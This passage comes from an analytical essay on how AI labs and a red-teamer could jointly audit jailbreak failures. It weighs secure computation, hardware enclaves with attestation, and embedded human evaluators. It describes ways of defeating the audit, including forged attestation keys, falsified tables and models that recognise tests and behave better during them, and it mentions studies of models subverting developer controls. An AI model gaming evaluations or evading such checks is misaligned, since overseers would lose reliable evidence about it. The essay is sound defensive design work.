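But this noise hides only which prompts C failed on, and hardly hides how many. If R publishes the totals with and without C, each with this noise, their difference is still C's 60 failures, give or take about 2. For 60 rows together, the permitted factor grows from e to e⁶⁰, which is too large to give any protection.

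To hide a lab's whole table, the parties have to set Δ to the most that one table could change the total:

| What the noise hides, at ε = 1 | Δ | Standard deviation of the noise | Effect on the total of 260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | 1.4 | Hardly noticeable |
| A lab's table, if f allows at most 300 failures | 300 | 424 | Noise larger than the total |
| A lab's table, with up to 1,000 failures | 1,000 | 1,414 | Noise more than five times the total |

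With a bound of 1,000, the published total would be negative 39% of the time and within 100 of the truth less than 10% of the time. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the total would require an ε of about 54, which would allow a change in one input to alter the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e⁵⁴, or about 3 × 10²³.

The noise would matter less with more participants, because it stays the same size while the total grows. Noise of 1,414 failures in 3,000 runs changes the pooled failure rate by 47 percentage points. With 69 participants, as many as there were employers in the Boston wage-gap study, the same noise would change it by about 2 points. With only three labs, no setting of ε both hides a whole lab and leaves a useful total, so the parties have to protect the labs' totals by limiting who receives the result.

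Repeating a query also weakens the protection that noise gives. If A enters its table with one failure and sees a count with the smaller noise, it can guess the true answer about 70% of the time. Averaging 25 runs with fresh noise would raise that to about 96%. The values of ε add up over runs, so the parties must set a total and divide it among the queries. With a total of 1 for two queries, each gets 0.5, and the noise on each doubles to a standard deviation of 2.8.

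### Who draws the noise

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so if R drew the random number, R could work out the exact count. Poddar and colleagues point out that the parties can instead draw it together inside the protocol. Each party enters random bits, and the circuit combines them and generates the noise from the result. If the circuit combines the bits by XOR, one honest party is enough to make the result unpredictable.

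Adding noise for differential privacy works in a protocol that runs f as one circuit. Poddar and colleagues leave open how to combine noise with Senate's method of splitting f into smaller circuits. A differential privacy mechanism determines where in the computation the noise goes. Chorus, for example, rewrites a database query into a version that is private by design. But Senate determines which parties run each part of the computation, so an existing mechanism may lose its guarantee when some parties cheat.

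Suppose A and B add noise in the small circuit that only they run. If both cheat, they can pick the noise themselves, and the next circuit can't detect this, because an honest draw could have produced any number they pick. Adding all the noise in the last circuit, which all four parties run, would probably be safe for a simple count, but the Senate paper doesn't prove it. A first audit can avoid the question by using a single circuit, which is feasible at this size.

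Noise could also replace some of the padding that hides how many rows each lab enters. According to Poddar and colleagues, the Shrinkwrap system uses differential privacy this way to hide the sizes of intermediate results, which makes the computation more efficient. But the added noise would use up part of the total ε, and the audit's lists are too short for the saving to matter.

### What competition authorities would look at

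Antitrust authorities also consider what the labs learn about each other from the result and whether it could weaken competition between them. A figure is equally useful to a rival whether it comes from an MPC protocol or an email.

US antitrust enforcement shows the risk of pooling data through an intermediary. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that consultants and trade associations often survey an industry and return aggregated figures on costs, salaries or output. One such service, Agri Stats, recently settled with the US Department of Justice (DOJ). It had allegedly given meat producers sensitive information that let them raise prices and cut production, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Agri Stats played much the same role as T, since the producers could learn about each other without exchanging figures directly.

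US companies have little official guidance on where the limits are. The DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors on December 11, 2024, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies are still enforcing the law, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a continued focus on the sharing of competitively sensitive information.

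The agencies have also withdrawn policy statements for health care, first issued in 1993, which included a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the weight. These conditions limit what a participant can learn by subtracting its own data from the result. A joint audit by three labs would not have met them, because it has fewer than five contributors and lab A alone accounts for 46% of the 260 failures.

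The subject of the audit should count in the labs' favour. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the agencies once described the exchange of technical information about cyber threats as "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". A count of shared jailbreaks is much more like such information than like prices. A ranking of the labs, or a bit that shows whether a rival has crossed a loss limit, is closer to commercial intelligence because it concerns product quality or research progress.

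Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the EU's highest court held that an exchange of information can break this rule by itself, without any agreement on prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also cover exchanges through a third party. They treat figures as less risky if nobody can trace them to a particular company. Whether figures are traceable again depends on whether a rival can work out an individual company's figure by subtraction.

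Neither side has approved anything like a joint safety audit. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them.

Much of the recent dispute is about companies agreeing to slow AI development, rather than about joint audits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes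 a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown. A joint audit requires no such agreement, and the labs would be wise to keep any discussion of a pause out of it.

They also shouldn't assume that a good purpose will excuse a harmful exchange. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a panel of antitrust experts' views on whether safety cooperation needs special treatment. One expert said that a Supreme Court decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing other kinds of benefits, such as safety, against harm to competition. Another said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the panel opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help.

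The Mercatus Center points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as one option the labs have under existing law. The Act limits the damages that joint ventures face if they file proper notice. Courts must also judge covered ventures by the "rule of reason", weighing their actual effects on competition instead of presuming them illegal. Lawyers would have to decide whether an audit qualifies.

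Several of the Chamber's experts recommend a business review letter, in which the DOJ states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. An MPC audit suits this procedure unusually well, because the labs can show the DOJ the exact function f, the list of queries and everyone who will receive a result. They should also disclose what each lab could infer about the others by subtracting its own input from the result. If only R receives the count, they will have little to disclose on this point. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but those plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that the labs had learned anything about each other.

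## Choosing between secure computation, a hardware enclave and a human auditor

The DOJ or a lab's own board could reasonably ask why the parties need an MPC protocol, since R could test the models inside an enclave or auditors could read the labs' records in person. Frontier labs have already tried both. Unlike MPC, an enclave can run a large model on secret prompts, and a human auditor can notice a problem that nobody thought to write into f.

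### The 2024 trial

OpenMined ran its first trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body now called the AI Security Institute. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation over data that neither would show the other, so they used public stand-ins for the secret data. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions.

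Each organisation also published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The real model and questions then went into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 71 seconds of that to transfer the assets, run the test and return the results. People spent the other 96% agreeing on what to run.

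The trial left some secrets exposed. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2, but a lab would probably object to revealing the architecture of a frontier model.

### Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't read

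The 2026 pilots used real secrets. Trask and colleagues loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller proprietary models, into an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

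OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

This protects the prompts well, but a lab can't contest a verdict if it can't read its own model's answers. In a joint audit, R would have to show the lab any disputed answers and then replace the prompts that produced them.

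The paper gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence that the method works for one small model, but not evidence of how safe that model is.

### How attestation works

An enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a key that it creates at startup and destroys when it stops. The machine's operator therefore can't read the data, but could still have loaded different software from what R expects. Attestation lets R check this before it sends anything:

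1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
2. The developers publish their source code in a form that anyone can build into exactly the same file, bit for bit. R, or someone R trusts, builds it and learns which hashes to expect.
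3. R sends the enclave a random number, which the signed report has to include so that nobody can reuse an old report. R checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes. If they all match, R sends its prompts over an encrypted channel whose key is also in the report.

R then knows which program will handle the prompts, but still has to judge whether the program is safe. If the program allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after R had checked the report. Software in an enclave therefore has to leave out such features.

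### Approving code with parts blacked out

PySyft, the OpenMined software used in the pilots, runs code only after both parties approve it. But the code that runs B's model contains trade secrets, and R's evaluation code might show what R is looking for. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data over the network, so R can be fairly confident that B's hidden code won't send R's prompts anywhere.

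Hidden code could still leak data through the result. For example, R's code could copy some of B's weights into the file of answers that R is allowed to receive. The allow-list for R's code therefore also has to exclude functions that could reveal B's secrets. Sending the result only to R prevents B's code from using it to leak R's prompts to B.

The party that hosts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. A lab that hosts its own test could therefore stop it halfway, so the rule that R investigates unexplained aborts should cover enclave runs too.

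### What the pilots left unsolved

The allow-list didn't cover everything in the Gemini test. The model relies on functions Google hasn't published, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all of the code and accepted this.

Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because they also depend on private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means evaluators have to trust Google more.

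This last gap looks like the most serious, because in these pilots the cloud operator was also the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. That weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data and have little reason to.

Physical attacks weaken the argument further. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could tap the connection between its processor and memory with fairly cheap equipment. One such attack, TEE.fail, extracted keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen key, an attacker could forge a report that passes off an ordinary computer as an enclave, and R would send its prompts to a machine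 that the attacker can read. Software updates can fix some vulnerabilities, and a verifier can reject outdated versions, but neither prevents physical access to the hardware.

Someone always has physical access to the enclave's hardware, so the parties have to decide who. R's prompts are at greater risk if B hosts the enclave, and B's weights are at greater risk if an outside company does. B will probably insist on hosting, since R can write new prompts far more easily than B can replace a frontier model. R could then ask for an independent inspector to check the servers before and during the test.

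The enclave's computing overhead is much less of a problem. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing a 2023 figure from NVIDIA rather than a measurement from the pilot. Even a 50% overhead would be tiny compared with the factor of a thousand or more for private inference under MPC.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. The Gemini test used a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 13 such GPUs just to hold the parameters. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but OpenMined warned after the first trial that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

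For now, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, as they would probably be in an MPC audit.

### Auditors inside the labs

Labs have also begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so METR examines the evidence and publishes its conclusions instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

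A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

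| Assessor and lab | Scale | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results about models used only internally |
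| METR at OpenAI, first phase | One training run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar Apollo from publishing information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

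Transluce negotiated similar protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms let readers judge how much the redactions matter, but readers still can't see what was redacted.

OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before publishing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a working jailbreak. If a finding bears on whether to release a model, the agreement should set a deadline, because the warning could otherwise arrive after the release.

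Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its employees have close social ties to people at the labs, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. The point about authority seems to hold for any voluntary arrangement, including an MPC audit. But social ties matter more for an auditor than for a protocol that counts verdicts, because they could affect the auditor's judgement.

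Human auditors are also expensive. Six people working for four months put in about 3,800 hours, four times the estimate for preparing the whole MPC audit, and they cover only one lab. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic adds that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

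Evaluators who work on a lab's devices may expose their own methods to it. Bucknall and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing ways of testing proprietary models were especially poor at protecting evaluators' privacy. A hardware enclave might solve this problem, but embedding evaluators in the lab does not.

### One auditor, four rivals

METR has already played much the same role as T. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). METR then assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions.

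The pilot weakens the case for MPC, which rests partly on the assumption that rivals won't show their secrets to a common outsider, because four labs showed theirs to METR. But METR didn't need a complete, prompt-by-prompt list of every lab's failures, which the labs might be less willing to hand over. The pilot also left METR knowing a great deal about several competitors, which is the recursive oversight problem that Bluemke and colleagues describe.

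### What a count can't show

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

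METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material that the public couldn't see. The reviewers of Anthropic's February report had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

An MPC audit that returns only a count would leave out all such examples. Suppose two audits each find nine severe prompts that defeat every model. In one, the prompts are versions of a single old trick, and the answers contain little that isn't in a textbook. In the other, nine unrelated prompts each produce working instructions for an attack. R's severity ratings cover the prompts and not the answers, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell the two cases apart.

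The table of verdicts may also cover the wrong stage of development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Some of the most severe risks may come from models that a company uses internally, and many of these risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An enclave that tests the finished model would miss them too.

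### What regulators can demand

MPC, enclave tests and embedded auditors have all depended on the labs' consent. In every deployment of OpenMined's system that Beers and Toner knew of, the owner of the model or data could reject any question. They suggest legislation as a backstop, so that companies can't decline important research.

The EU's AI Act already gives regulators such powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the interface through which customers' software uses the model) or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a developer that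 refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these fines became available in August 2026.

If R were the Commission, it could therefore test A's, B's and C's models itself. The labs would see its prompts if it used their ordinary APIs. "Other technical means" could plausibly include an enclave, though Article 92 doesn't mention one.

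The fines could also make false inputs much riskier. A 3% fine on a lab with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, far more than the $24 million needed to deter C in the earlier spot-check example. But the fine applies to information that the Commission has formally requested, and probably not to a table that a lab enters voluntarily. The Commission could try to close this gap by formally requesting a statement that the committed table is complete and accurate.

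US state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As signed, it gives the state no power comparable to Article 92 to evaluate models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

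Anthropic mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also offers voluntary testing. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations, which should inform voluntary standards.

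A regulator that can demand all the tables doesn't need MPC to add them up. But its powers end at its borders, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from sharing its data with regulators elsewhere. MPC might then be more useful between regulators, with each entering the data it has lawfully collected.

### The three methods compared

| | MPC on finished tables | Enclave | Embedded auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
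| Whom a lab or R must trust | Its own machine and the protocol's software, if the protocol withstands all other parties | The chip manufacturer, whoever has physical access, and the people who review the code | The auditor, and the lab that decides what the auditor sees |
| Can it run the models? | Not at frontier scale | Yes, though the pilots used small models | Yes, on the lab's own systems |
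| Can anyone read the transcripts? | No | The evaluator, if both parties agree | The auditor, within the agreed access |
| Assurance about the inputs | None without extra checks | Strong evidence that the loaded model gave the answers, but not that customers use the same model | Can compare the table with other records and question staff, but may miss what the lab doesn't show |
| Cost | Seconds or minutes of computing; weeks of preparation | Under 5% computing overhead by NVIDIA's figure; legal agreements and code review | Months of skilled work for each lab |

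An enclave could also add up the tables, as in the version of the Millionaires' Problem that Trask and colleagues describe. It would be simpler to program than MPC and at least as fast. But one successful attack on it would expose all three labs' tables, whereas no single machine holds them all when the four parties compute the sum by MPC. The audit's query runs so quickly under MPC that the labs can avoid this risk with little extra computation, but avoiding it when they run the models would take much more.

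### A design that uses all three

The parties could therefore use each method for the part it does best. Nobody has tested this combination, but it could work as follows:

1. Each lab publishes a hash of the weights it will test. R publishes a hash of its 1,000 prompts, which the labs no longer need to see. All parties approve the test code and the grader.
2. Each lab starts an enclave. R checks the attestation report and sends its prompts, and the lab loads its model. The enclave checks both against the published hashes.
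3. The enclave runs the model, grades the answers and signs a single record that includes hashes of the verdicts, the transcripts, the weights and the code. The lab receives the verdicts, listed by prompt ID. The transcripts stay encrypted, and opening one requires both the lab's key and the auditor's.
4. A, B, C and R run the MPC protocol. The circuit checks each table against its signed hash, applies R's severity list and counts the prompts that defeat all three models. Only R receives the result.
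5. If the count is 5 or more, R also receives the prompt IDs, and an auditor reads the transcripts for them. The auditor also reads a random sample from each lab, whatever the count.

The signed record prevents C from deleting 30 failures or changing their verdicts, and it prevents A from entering a table with one invented failure to probe its rivals. The labs never see the prompts, so they can't patch their models against them. A lab might still try to run the test several times and keep the best table, but each run needs R's prompts, and R can refuse to send them twice.

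The MPC step also reduces what the auditor has to read. If the count is nine, the auditor reads 27 of the 3,000 transcripts, one from each lab for each of the nine prompts. That is enough to see whether the nine failures have a common cause, and takes perhaps a day. The random sample tests the grader. If the grader is wrong on 5% of answers, a sample of 100 would usually put the error rate between about 1% and 9%.

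A single auditor should read all 27 transcripts, because the purpose is to compare labs. Each lab can have its own auditor for the random samples, ideally one who already works there and can ask how the lab chose the model version for the test. The auditors need the right to publish a warning that the count is misleading, even if the lab redacts the reasons. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a template for this.

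R's prompts are probably the weakest point, because they are now in three enclaves. If each enclave had a 5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. The labs' secrets are less exposed, since a broken enclave would reveal only one lab's weights and table. But a lab that extracted an attestation key could sign a false table, and the auditor's spot checks would then be the main protection.

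The design also can't show whether customers get the model that was audited, or whether the model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Embedded auditors can at least look for signs that the model recognised the test, both in its reasoning and in its everyday use inside the lab.

A first audit could go ahead before enclaves can hold the largest models. An auditor inside each lab could watch the test run, check which model the lab loaded and sign the hash of the table. R could no longer keep its prompts secret and would have to trust the auditors' signatures, but the MPC step would stay the same. Each lab could switch to an enclave later without the others changing anything.
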